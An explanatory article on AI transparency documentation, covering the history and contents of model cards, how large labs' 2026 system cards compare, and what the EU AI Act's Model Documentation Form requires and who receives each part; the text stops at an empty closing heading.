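# Transparency toolkits for AI developers: model cards, fine-tuning dataset logs and safety-evaluation templates

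## What developer documentation is and who reads it

AI developer documentation consists of standard written records in which developers describe what a model is for, what data they trained it on, how it performed in tests and where it fails. The best known is the model card, which developers release with the model. Other records cover the training data or safety tests. A transparency toolkit is a collection of templates for these records, often with software that fills in parts of them automatically.

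No single standard exists for developer documentation. The closest is *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It provides templates for documenting datasets and models, and its use is voluntary. NIST plans to submit the finished text to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC through the committee that represents the United States, but they may not adopt it. NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 16, 2026, ahead of a further and possibly final revision.

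A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and businesses can build it into many products. Large language models, which produce text, are the familiar example. The EU's AI Act defines the term legally as a model that, in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker puts it on the market. Under the same article, a provider develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A downstream provider builds an AI system on a model, usually one that another company made. If a software firm buys access to a language model and sells hospitals a note-taking assistant built on it, the firm is a downstream provider, and the company that trained and sells the language model is the model's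 provider.

### How developers make a general-purpose model

Documentation preserves facts about how a model was made that nobody can recover from the finished product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into six stages, which overlap in practice.

Developers start by collecting a huge number of examples from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. Only they know which sources they used, on what terms, and what they discarded.

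In the next step, pre-training, the developer feeds the data to a neural network, a program made of many connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. Those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. The process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At the end, the developer knows the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Outsiders can only estimate this number unless the company publishes it, and a company may stop publishing it. AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of how much AI companies disclose.

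Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset to change its behaviour. They might train it on a collection of radiological images, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Some of the examples are synthetic data, which an AI model has generated. The size of a dataset is a poor guide to its importance. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model, so a company could accurately describe billions of web pages in its training data and still leave out the examples that most changed the model's behaviour.

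Fine-tuning also splits knowledge of a model's training data between developers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and fine-tune, whether or not its original developer publishes the training data. The original developer then knows nothing about the fine-tuning data, and whoever fine-tunes the model may know very little about the original training data.

Between rounds of fine-tuning, developers test the model and adjust it until the results satisfy them. Some tests measure skill, while safety evaluations check whether the model can or does behave harmfully under stated conditions, for instance whether it will help someone write malicious code. The developer sees all its own test results, including those it never publishes, and knows which faults it fixed and which it chose not to fix.

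Before release, developers usually combine the model with other components into a system. The *Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers then either publish the weights or keep them and let customers use the model over the internet. If they keep the weights, they can continue to monitor how people use the model, which gives them further information that outsiders lack.

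Most outsiders cannot afford to repeat a developer's work and compare results, because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, and training costs at the frontier have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Researchers also cannot reliably infer from a model's outputs what inside the model caused them, so they depend on what the developer chooses or is required to write down. Developers have legitimate reasons for withholding information, such as protecting trade secrets and the security of the model, but doing so can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most opaque about training data, training compute and what happens after release. Companies tend to publish test results, but they explain their methods in so little detail that outsiders can make only limited use of the results.

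### Where the documents came from

Electronics manufacturers supply every component, however simple, with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed datasheets for the data behind AI models. A dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, how others should use it and who maintains it. The questions were meant to make creators reflect while they could still change course, so the researchers did not want software to answer them. They also ruled out using datasheets to track versions or to prove what a dataset contains.

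Model cards followed within the year. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommended releasing every model with a record of one or two pages, chiefly so that readers could see what its makers had intended it for and how well it worked for different groups of people. The paper's two worked examples, a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments, were both single-purpose models. *The Landscape of ML Documentation Tools*, a survey by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download, traces the idea of model cards to datasheets and to Data Statements, a similar scheme for language data.

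Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM modeled *FactSheets* (2018) on a different industrial custom, the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states in writing, based on its own tests, that its product meets a standard. They wanted suppliers to document the finished AI service, which may contain many models and datasets, because a system can be unsafe even when all its parts are safe.

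AI developers borrowed the datasheet from electronics without the standard measurements behind it. As Gebru and colleagues point out, a component's datasheet relies on international standards for manufacturing conditions and tests, and close to 20,000 experts take part in the IEC's standards work. A buyer can compare two capacitors because both makers measured the same thing in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues remarked that the AI field had no standard stress tests and no standard format for reporting them. Arnold and colleagues argued that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test conditions, since they might choose flattering ones. That argument still applies, given how little companies explain about their methods.

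Software for producing model cards arrived in 2020, when Google released its Model Card Toolkit. The toolkit filled in performance statistics and the make-up of the data from records that the training software had already stored, according to Fang and Miao's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (2020). The developer still had to write the parts that need judgement: intended uses, limitations, trade-offs and ethical considerations. Google later turned the toolkit over to volunteers, as a contributor who posts as codesue announced in *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*. The code last changed in July 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. On September 27, 2024, the owner archived the repository, which made it read-only and left the code unmaintained. *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) lists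 six other card generators, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from two US government agencies.

### What developers write, and for whose eyes

Developers now document their models, data and tests. The usual document about a model is the model card. For the data, a developer can keep a dataset log, a running record of which data went into each training run, with its source, licence, version and processing. The developer can also publish a summary of the log. A report on safety tests should be based on an evaluation protocol, a written procedure that specifies the exact model version, tasks, settings, scoring and number of trials.

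The system card overlaps with other kinds of documentation. It is a long report on a model and its safeguards, and consists mostly of capability and safety tests. Amironesei and Dunietz leave whole systems out of the draft NIST templates because they judge documentation practice at that level less mature. The templates therefore do not cover the filters that a developer puts around a model, although ordinary users never use the model without them.

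A developer may publish any of these documents, share it only with customers, keep it on file for a regulator, or use it only inside the company. The amount of detail about a fine-tuning dataset's sources, for example, might depend on the reader. The internal log might list every file and its licence, while a regulator might receive a list of the main sources on request. A customer might learn only which languages and subjects the data cover, and the public page might have one sentence about the sources. The EU's Model Documentation Form, in which a provider records facts that the AI Act requires, is for customers and regulators rather than the public.

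Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to be less comprehensive than other documents, particularly where they involve trade secrets or personal information. They add that test results which help a customer can also help an attacker. A public model card with little detail is therefore weak evidence about the developer's internal records, which may be complete or almost nonexistent.

The readers want different things from these documents.

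| Reader | Where the reader usually finds the information | A decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Internal records | Whether to reuse a dataset in the next model |
| Downstream provider | Documents for customers | Which model to build a product on |
| Regulator, such as the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models | Files that the provider must hand over | Whether to open an investigation |
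| Independent researcher | Public documents | Whether to repeat a published test |
| Journalist | Public documents | Whether to challenge a company's claim in print |
| Rightsholder, such as an author or a publisher | Public documents | Whether to object to the use of a work |
| End-user, or a person whom a model's output affects | Public documents | Whether to rely on an answer or seek a remedy |

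No single document suits every reader. The Partnership on AI's *3.4.2 Suggested Documentation Sections for Models*, part of the nonprofit coalition's guidance for developers, says that a plain one-page account may suit the average consumer but gives policymakers and advocacy groups too little to audit when the stakes are high. A long technical record is too detailed for the average consumer, and may end up like terms of service that protect a company without informing anyone.

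Specialists are far more likely than the public to know of these documents. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end-users, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers (people who work in or advise on AI policy). They found that 32% of end-users knew of model cards, compared with 76% of builders and 70% of policymakers. For system cards, the figures were 29%, 73% and 68%. The researchers recruited end-users and builders mainly through a paid online platform and policymakers mainly through acquaintances, so the differences between the groups are more reliable than the exact share in each.

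In the same survey, respondents picked the three features they would find most useful in a given situation. When builders had to choose between models, 77% picked at least one feature that documentation usually covers, such as training data, benchmarks or audits, compared with 56% in an everyday information task. People seem to look for documentation when a decision depends on it, and most chatbot end-users rarely face such a decision.

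Documentation could still be useful even if few members of the public know about it. External scrutiny, the examination of a model or its developer by people outside the company, may need only one regulator or researcher who reads closely and finds a fault. Documentation might even do some good unread, since Amironesei and Dunietz observe that staff often behave differently when they expect their decisions to become visible. But the Partnership on AI warns that companies could also hide key information under a mass of less important disclosures, or document a model merely to claim that they had. The number of documents would rise in either case, so counting documents or completed fields cannot show which is happening. The evidence has to establish whether a duty to document just produces more documents or also leads outsiders to examine models better, so that they catch faults or false claims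 they would otherwise have missed.

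## What a model card contains

Before model cards, people compared models mainly by their scores on a whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections for a model card that cover far more than scores, and expected developers to adapt the list to the model and its readers.

| Section | What the developer writes | What a reader can do with it |
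|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model and when, its version, type and licence, and a contact address | Match a known bug to a version, or report a new one |
| Intended use | The tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Rule the model out for an unsuitable job |
| Factors | The groups of people, equipment and surroundings that might affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Find conditions that the developer never tested |
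| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why that way | Judge whether the measure counts the errors that matter |
| Evaluation data | The datasets used for testing, the reasons for choosing them and any processing | Repeat the test, if the data are public |
| Training data | The same facts about the training data or, failing that, the mix of groups in them | Anticipate biases that the model may have learned |
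| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations of factors | Find the group for which the model works worst |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and who might suffer them, and steps taken to reduce them | Decide which extra safeguards to add |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, and advice on use | Plan further tests before relying on the model |

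The choice of evaluation data matters because a model can do well on easy cases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing a workplace model on two datasets, one that matches the people who work there and one made up of people on whom the model is likely to perform poorly, such as children and the elderly.

### A worked example: the smile detector

"Model Cards for Model Reporting", a paper by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, includes two example cards. One is for a smile detector, a face-recognition network that the researchers fine-tuned to sort photographs into smiling and not smiling. They intended it for uses such as finding smiling photos, adding cartoon smiles to pictures, or giving blind people details of an image. They warned against using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only how a face looked.

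Under factors, the researchers listed gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. They tested only gender and age, the labels they had in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs that supplied both the training and test data. Comparing the two lists shows that they never checked the detector on different skin types, which they admit again under caveats.

The metrics section has four error rates. Let TP be the number of smiling faces that the detector labels correctly and TN the number of non-smiling faces that it labels correctly. FP is the number of non-smiling faces that it labels as smiling, and FN the number of smiling faces that it misses. Then:

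- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of non-smiling faces that the detector labels as smiling
- false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of smiling faces that it misses
- false discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP), the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong
- false omission rate = FN / (FN + TN), the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong

Which error rate matters most depends on a person's role. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the people watching want few false negatives and the people being watched want few false positives. They therefore recommend publishing all four error rates (false positive, false negative, false discovery and false omission) and explaining which ones the developer tried hardest to reduce.

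The detector scores each face, and the researchers set the threshold for a smile at 0.5. At that threshold, all four error rates were between 0.04 and 0.14. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than other groups, meaning that a much larger share of those labelled as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed more of their smiles. The figures for each group appear only in charts, so readers have to estimate them from the axis.

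Mitchell and colleagues concluded from these results that the detector might suit an app that picks out "fun moments" from a photo album, but perhaps not an app for a diverse public. They suggested fine-tuning the detector further on pictures of older men.

### Why developers should break results down by group

Results are disaggregated when a developer reports them separately for each group. Suppose a developer tests a model on 900 cases from group A and 100 from group B. The model gets 873 of group A's cases right (97%) and 77 of group B's (77%). The developer can truthfully report an overall accuracy of 95% (950 of 1,000), but readers could not tell from that figure that the error rate for group B is 23%, nearly eight times the 3% for group A.

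The figure for the smaller group is also less certain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 85% for group B, but only from about 96% to 98% for group A. This is one reason Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals beside the results.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommends reporting results for combinations of groups, which it calls intersectional results. It cites a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white women, and the Black factory workers were all men. A model could similarly do well for women on average and for Black people on average while failing Black women. Each further division leaves fewer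 cases in each group, however, so a developer needs a large test set to measure results for combinations precisely.

The test data also need labels for race, gender or age, which are sensitive and easy for outsiders to get wrong. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels people have chosen for themselves. Otherwise, they say, developers should state clearly that the labels reflect other people's perceptions.

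### The Hugging Face format

Most people who download open-weight models will see the version of the model card used on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes it as a text file called README.md in the same folder as the model. The main text covers roughly the same topics as the original nine sections. A header above it is written in YAML, a simple format of labelled lines that software can read. The header can include the licence, the base model (the existing model that the developer fine-tuned or otherwise altered), the training datasets, the test results and a link to a newer version. The site uses these entries to let visitors filter models, for example by licence or dataset.

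Software can check the form of some entries. Hugging Face's editing page offers a menu of common licences, and Striveworks, whose Chariot platform imports models from elsewhere, compares the licence entry with its own catalogue. Neither can establish that the developer had the right to release the model under that licence. Hugging Face can also infer the task many models perform from their configuration files, and can determine whether a model is a fine-tuned or compressed version of its base model, or a merger of several models.

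The datasets entry depends much more on the developer's honesty. Hugging Face links each named dataset it hosts to that dataset's page, but the link does not prove that the developer trained on it, and software cannot detect a dataset the developer left out. Test results fall in between. Hugging Face's example is a score of 64.59 for the model Yi-34B on a set of reasoning questions, with a public leaderboard as the source. Readers can check that score against the leaderboard, but if a score has no source, they must trust the developer or rerun the test.

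No automatic check covers the sections on intended uses, limitations and ethical risks. Mitchell and colleagues accepted from the start that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or not, and also recommended outside audits.

### How the card changed for general-purpose models

A smile detector's intended uses fit in a few lines, but a large language model has too many to list, from answering tax questions to writing computer code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has, in place of an intended-use section, a link to the company's usage policy, which lists prohibited uses and sets conditions for high-risk ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a similar link in a footnote. Neither policy lists the permitted tasks that the models do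 badly.

The breakdown of results has changed too. OpenAI reports scores by type of forbidden content, such as hate or self-harm, and by how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Results for different groups of people now take up little room. OpenAI's section on bias contains one test and fills less than a page. Anthropic devotes about five pages to political even-handedness, social bias and elections, and another four to performance in different languages.

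Developers disclose even less about training data. Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, and adds some detail about how its web crawler behaves. OpenAI mentions public information from the internet, material from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Neither description names a dataset or gives a quantity, so neither meets the minimum that Mitchell and colleagues set for confidential data, which was to report the mix of groups in the data.

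Capability and safety tests now take up most of a model card. The table compares documents from three laboratories by their page numbers. For Google DeepMind, it uses the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanies a separate model card.

| Document | Length | Chemical and biological risks | Other large parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 317 pages | 16 pages | Alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend (119 pages); capabilities (56); the model's own possible welfare (34) |
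| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 80 pages | 11 pages | Alignment (17 pages); cybersecurity (11); whether the models could speed up AI research (11); safeguards against severe harm (11) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | More than 31 pages, plus the model card | About 11 pages, including radiological and nuclear risks | Method of assessment and outside testing (8 pages); safeguards (5) |

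The three companies give similar amounts of space to chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's card is much longer than OpenAI's, mainly because of its chapters on alignment, capabilities and welfare. OpenAI's card has no chapter on welfare or general capabilities. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi complained that an earlier version of the OpenAI card was "a light read" that lacked much of what Anthropic publishes.

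A social-media thread in July 2026 gave the lengths of the model cards as 319 pages for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. Anthropic's June 25 revision ends on page 317, but Bike4Mind's archive page, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, also gives 319, so the thread may have relied on an earlier revision. OpenAI's July 9 card is 80 pages long. The figure of 77 probably comes from an earlier preview card, which OpenAI had promised to update when the models became generally available.

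The Gemini figure is misleading because it matches the length of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), which has a cover and 25 numbered pages. That report deals only with severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Google released a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) in the same month, which covers training data and intended uses. Google DeepMind puts its full safety results in such reports and summarises them in its model cards, so anyone comparing Google's openness with that of its rivals has to read both.

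A longer card is not necessarily easier to check. A better standard, proposed in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, is whether an outsider can follow the developer's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, even a candid and detailed card gives the reader little more than the company's opinion. Few readers will have time to check a long card this way. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that condenses the cards of 28 models into trading cards, puts OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, or about two hours of reading, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had imagined one or two pages.

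### Where cards fail

Developers can publish a model on Hugging Face without a card or with sections missing, according to the platform's *LLM Course documentation*. A blank ethical considerations section could mean that the developer looked for risks and found none, or that it never looked. Mitchell and colleagues suggested stating when the developer had considered a risk but could not determine its size.

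Large companies have also released models before publishing their cards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro and still hadn't published a card, a week after a spokesperson had called one "forthcoming". Fortune also reported that OpenAI had decided against a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

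The second example card in the original paper, for a toxic-comment detector, gives results for two versions of the software. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated them much more evenly. Anyone who relied on a card for version 1 would have misjudged version 5, so Mitchell and colleagues wanted an updated card with every release.

Identifying the model a card describes is harder when several versions share a name. In August 2026 OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but left the July version in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's further card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the versions by month. In 2025 Google DeepMind had to rename one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a footnote to its card, because it had reused that version's original name, "Preview", for a later one. An old reference to results for the "Preview" could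 therefore lead a reader to the wrong model.

Developers also revise the cards themselves. Anthropic lists its changes at the front, and not all are trivial. Within two days of release it altered one of Fable 5's safeguards and rewrote the description, and two weeks later it corrected the summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page has a date beside each card but no list of changes.

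One model card can cover several models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 covers three, called Sol, Terra and Luna. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts about gore, where 1 is a perfect score, Sol scored 0.708, Terra 0.600 and Luna 0.585, compared with 0.800 for the earlier GPT-5.5. Because OpenAI reports these scores separately, a customer choosing Luna, the cheapest model, can see how it did on this test. But OpenAI's forecast of how often users would actually receive forbidden content covers only Sol.

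Sometimes a company does not test every product that a card covers. OpenAI generally treated its safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer. It tested Pro separately only where it expected the difference to matter. This is reasonable if OpenAI correctly predicts where the difference will matter, but outsiders cannot check that without results for both. Anthropic tested some behaviours in Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, and others in Claude Mythos 5, where it has lifted some of those safeguards. It notes which one it used each time, but a reader who misses the note could think Fable 5 is as capable at hacking as Mythos 5.

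Google's card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots reason about physical space, does not describe the architecture. Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the card for the underlying model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Warnings in a model card can be too vague to act on. Mitchell and colleagues gave "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" as an example of a good warning (a token is a word or part of a word). A developer can act on that by blocking short texts. In the introduction to its Claude card, Anthropic writes only that "Output quality varies by language". The company measured the differences, but the warning is on page 12 and the results begin on page 299, so a reader who stops at the warning will not know which languages to avoid.

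## The European Union's Model Documentation Form and the power to demand it

Developers largely decide what to put in a model card. The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum for what a provider must record about a general-purpose AI model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand that record and to fine providers that withhold it.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page contains the legal text. Paragraph 1(a) requires providers to write technical documentation about a model, keep it up to date, and supply it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Paragraph 1(b) requires them to give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Some open-source models are exempt from both requirements. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the documentation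 for authorities, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information for downstream providers.

The Model Documentation Form combines the two lists so that a provider can record everything in one place. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, by Oliver and Bommasani, includes the form as an appendix and makes its use optional. Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to recording all the information listed in the form, but they may set it out in another way. Following the Code, even by completing every field of the form, is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

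The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* Companies that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

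### What the provider fills in

The *Model Documentation Form* has eight groups of fields, with suggested lengths of 20 to 400 words for most written answers. The provider starts with its legal name, the model's name, the release dates worldwide and in the EU, and a list of the publicly available versions the document covers. For the authorities, the provider adds evidence that the model is authentic. If people can download the model, this can be a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered. If they can only use the model online, it can be the web address where they access it.

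The provider must also list the model's dependencies, meaning any general-purpose models already on the market that it fine-tuned or otherwise modified to build the new one. A reader can then also look for the original developer's documents. A model used only to generate training examples does not seem to count as a dependency. The provider describes that model elsewhere in the form, under its methods of producing synthetic data, and only the authorities receive that part.

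The form then covers the model's properties. The provider can describe the architecture as briefly as the form's own example, "a transformer architecture", which fits almost every large language model. The provider also gives the authorities about 100 words on the model's design, then records the kinds of input and output the model handles, their maximum size and the number of parameters.

Under distribution and licences, the provider lists every channel through which people in the EU can get the model. It also gives the level of access, which ranges from black-box access, where users see only inputs and outputs, to access to the weights. Authorities receive a link to the licence, while downstream providers receive a description of its type. The AI Office and downstream providers get a list of anything else the provider has released, such as training data or evaluation code.

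The group on use includes the company's acceptable use policy and a description, in about 200 words, of either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts. The company has the same choice when it describes the kinds of AI system that customers can build on the model. It could therefore complete both fields with only prohibitions, and readers would not learn which permitted tasks the model does badly. Three other fields in this group, on the tools, hardware and software needed to run the model, are only for downstream providers.

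Providers have about 400 words to describe the stages of training and what they optimised the model to do, and 200 to explain their main training choices. The form's sample answer describes a model that first learned to predict the next word and was then trained on human preferences. So many models fit that description that this part of the form is useful only if providers go well beyond the sample.

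The fields on data cover the examples that the developer used for training, testing and validation (checking and adjusting the model during development). Six tick-boxes give their provenance: web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data, and data from other sources. The authorities also receive descriptions of:

- how the provider obtained, selected and labelled the data, and how it acquired the rights to data from third parties
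- the subjects, regions and languages that the data cover
- how the provider looked for unsuitable sources, such as illegal content or child sexual abuse material
- how it dealt with biases in the data.

No field calls for a list of datasets by name. A provider with a thorough dataset log could complete this group quickly, but an authority could not reconstruct the log from the answers.

The last two groups cover computing and energy. The provider reports how long training took, how many operations it needed and how much electricity it used. It also reports the compute for a sample task after training, such as generating 100,000 tokens on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. If a data-centre company withholds the information needed to estimate the electricity, the provider may enter "N/A", but must state what is missing.

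Article 53 allows the Commission to specify how providers measure compute and energy, so that their figures are comparable and verifiable. Until it does, each provider chooses and describes its own method, so two companies' energy figures may measure different things. AI documentation has had this weakness from the beginning, unlike electronics datasheets.

### Who receives what

Three columns of boxes beside the fields show which items are for the AI Office, which for national authorities and which for downstream providers. Downstream providers should receive their items without having to ask. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office sends a request that states its legal basis and purpose, and the request may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. They are most likely to need the form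 when they check a high-risk AI system that one company has built on another's model, such as software that screens job applicants.

The form has no column for the public. Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to consider publishing some or all of the information, but require them to publish only contact details for requests. Journalists, researchers and rightsholders must rely on the separate public summary of training content and on whatever else the company chooses to release.

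Recipients also get different levels of precision. Suppose a provider trains a model with 73 billion parameters on 6.4 trillion tokens, using 2,000 chips for 40 days and 2,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. The least precise answers the form allows for each recipient are as follows.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 73 billion | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
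| Size of training data | 6.4 trillion tokens | 6 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| Training time | 40 days, or 80,000 chip-days | 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Training compute | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing |
| Electricity for training | 2,000 MWh | 2,000 MWh | Nothing |

The blanks in the last column follow from Annex XII, which does not include compute, energy or the amount of data. The range for parameters does not come from the law. Both annexes refer to the "number of parameters", but the Code's drafters chose to require the exact number only for the AI Office.

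The AI Office can use its more precise figures to check them against one another. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

That gives 6 × (7.3 × 10¹⁰) × (6.4 × 10¹²), or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the figure in the table. If a provider reported a tenth of that, the AI Office would have reason to ask the provider to explain the difference.

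A national authority can do the same calculation with its rougher figures. The resulting estimate is between about 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This range is narrower than the order of magnitude the authority officially receives, so rounding the compute figure conceals less than it appears to. The calculation works less well for the largest models. The highest range on the form is "more than 1 trillion parameters", so an authority could not tell a model with 2 trillion parameters from one with 20 trillion. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and the form has no field for how many.

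The written descriptions withheld from downstream providers may matter more to them than the withheld numbers. A firm building a note-taking assistant for hospitals, for example, learns from the form whether the model's training data came from web crawling or user data, and how the provider cleaned them. But the field that covers subjects and languages is for the authorities only, so the firm might not find out whether the data included medical text, or much text in Polish.

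Downstream providers can ask signatories for any additional information they need to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, and signatories promise to provide it, normally within 14 days. Signatories may still protect trade secrets, and a small customer may not know what to ask for.

### No field for test results

Model cards from Anthropic and OpenAI consist mostly of test results, with little about training data. The Model Documentation Form requires much more about training data and little about testing. Providers must state how much test data they used, but the form has no field for test scores, on safety or anything else.

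The gap comes from the Act, which includes evaluation results in the technical documentation under Article 53(1)(a) but leaves the minimum contents to Annex XI. Section 1 of the annex, which applies to every provider, does not list any results. Only Section 2 requires providers to describe their evaluations and the results, along with any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It applies to models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The Code covers these duties in its safety and security chapter, so the AI Office receives the results in a different document from the Model Documentation Form.

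The provider of a less capable model can therefore complete the form without reporting any evaluation results. It is doubtful whether that satisfies Article 53(1)(a), since the article explicitly mentions results and Annex XI is only a minimum, so a cautious provider would attach them.

The omission matters most to downstream providers. Article 53(1)(b) requires the documentation to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but Annex XII and the form have no item for either. The hospital firm would have to find error rates in the public model card, request them, or run its own tests.

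### Updates, old versions and confidentiality

A signatory must have the information ready when it places the model on the market, and update it when something relevant changes, including when it releases an updated version of the same model. It must keep earlier versions until 10 years after the model went on the market. The form has spaces for a version number and the date of the last update. An investigator could compare what a provider recorded before and after an incident, which is often impossible with a model card that a company has edited without saying so.

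Signatories also commit to checking the quality of the information and protecting it from unintended changes. Oliver and Bommasani encourage them to follow established technical standards for this but do not name any.

Article 78 of the Act obliges anyone who receives the information to keep it confidential, particularly trade secrets and intellectual property, and to store it securely. Article 53 extends this protection to everything obtained under it. Providers can therefore be more candid with the AI Office than they would be in public. But an outside researcher who has estimated a model's training compute cannot compare the estimate with the figure in the form. If that figure is wrong, the AI Office will probably have to discover the error without outside help.

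### What the Commission can do

The Commission's first power, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, is to demand the provider's documentation or any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. It could ask for the test results that the form omits, or for the records behind a compute figure. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider must supply and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on a provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

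If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access to the model, including its source code, online or by other means.

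An evaluation can test claims about how a model behaves but is a poor way to check most of the form. Questioning the model won't reveal how much electricity the company used or how it acquired a dataset. To check those fields, the AI Office depends on more documents from the company or on someone who knows that the first ones were wrong.

The Commission can also require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for intentional or negligent breaches as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could face a fine of up to EUR 300 million.

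The AI Office prefers to hold technical dialogues with providers before using any of these powers. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The dialogues had been under way since August 2025, when the duties took effect but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

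### The first requests

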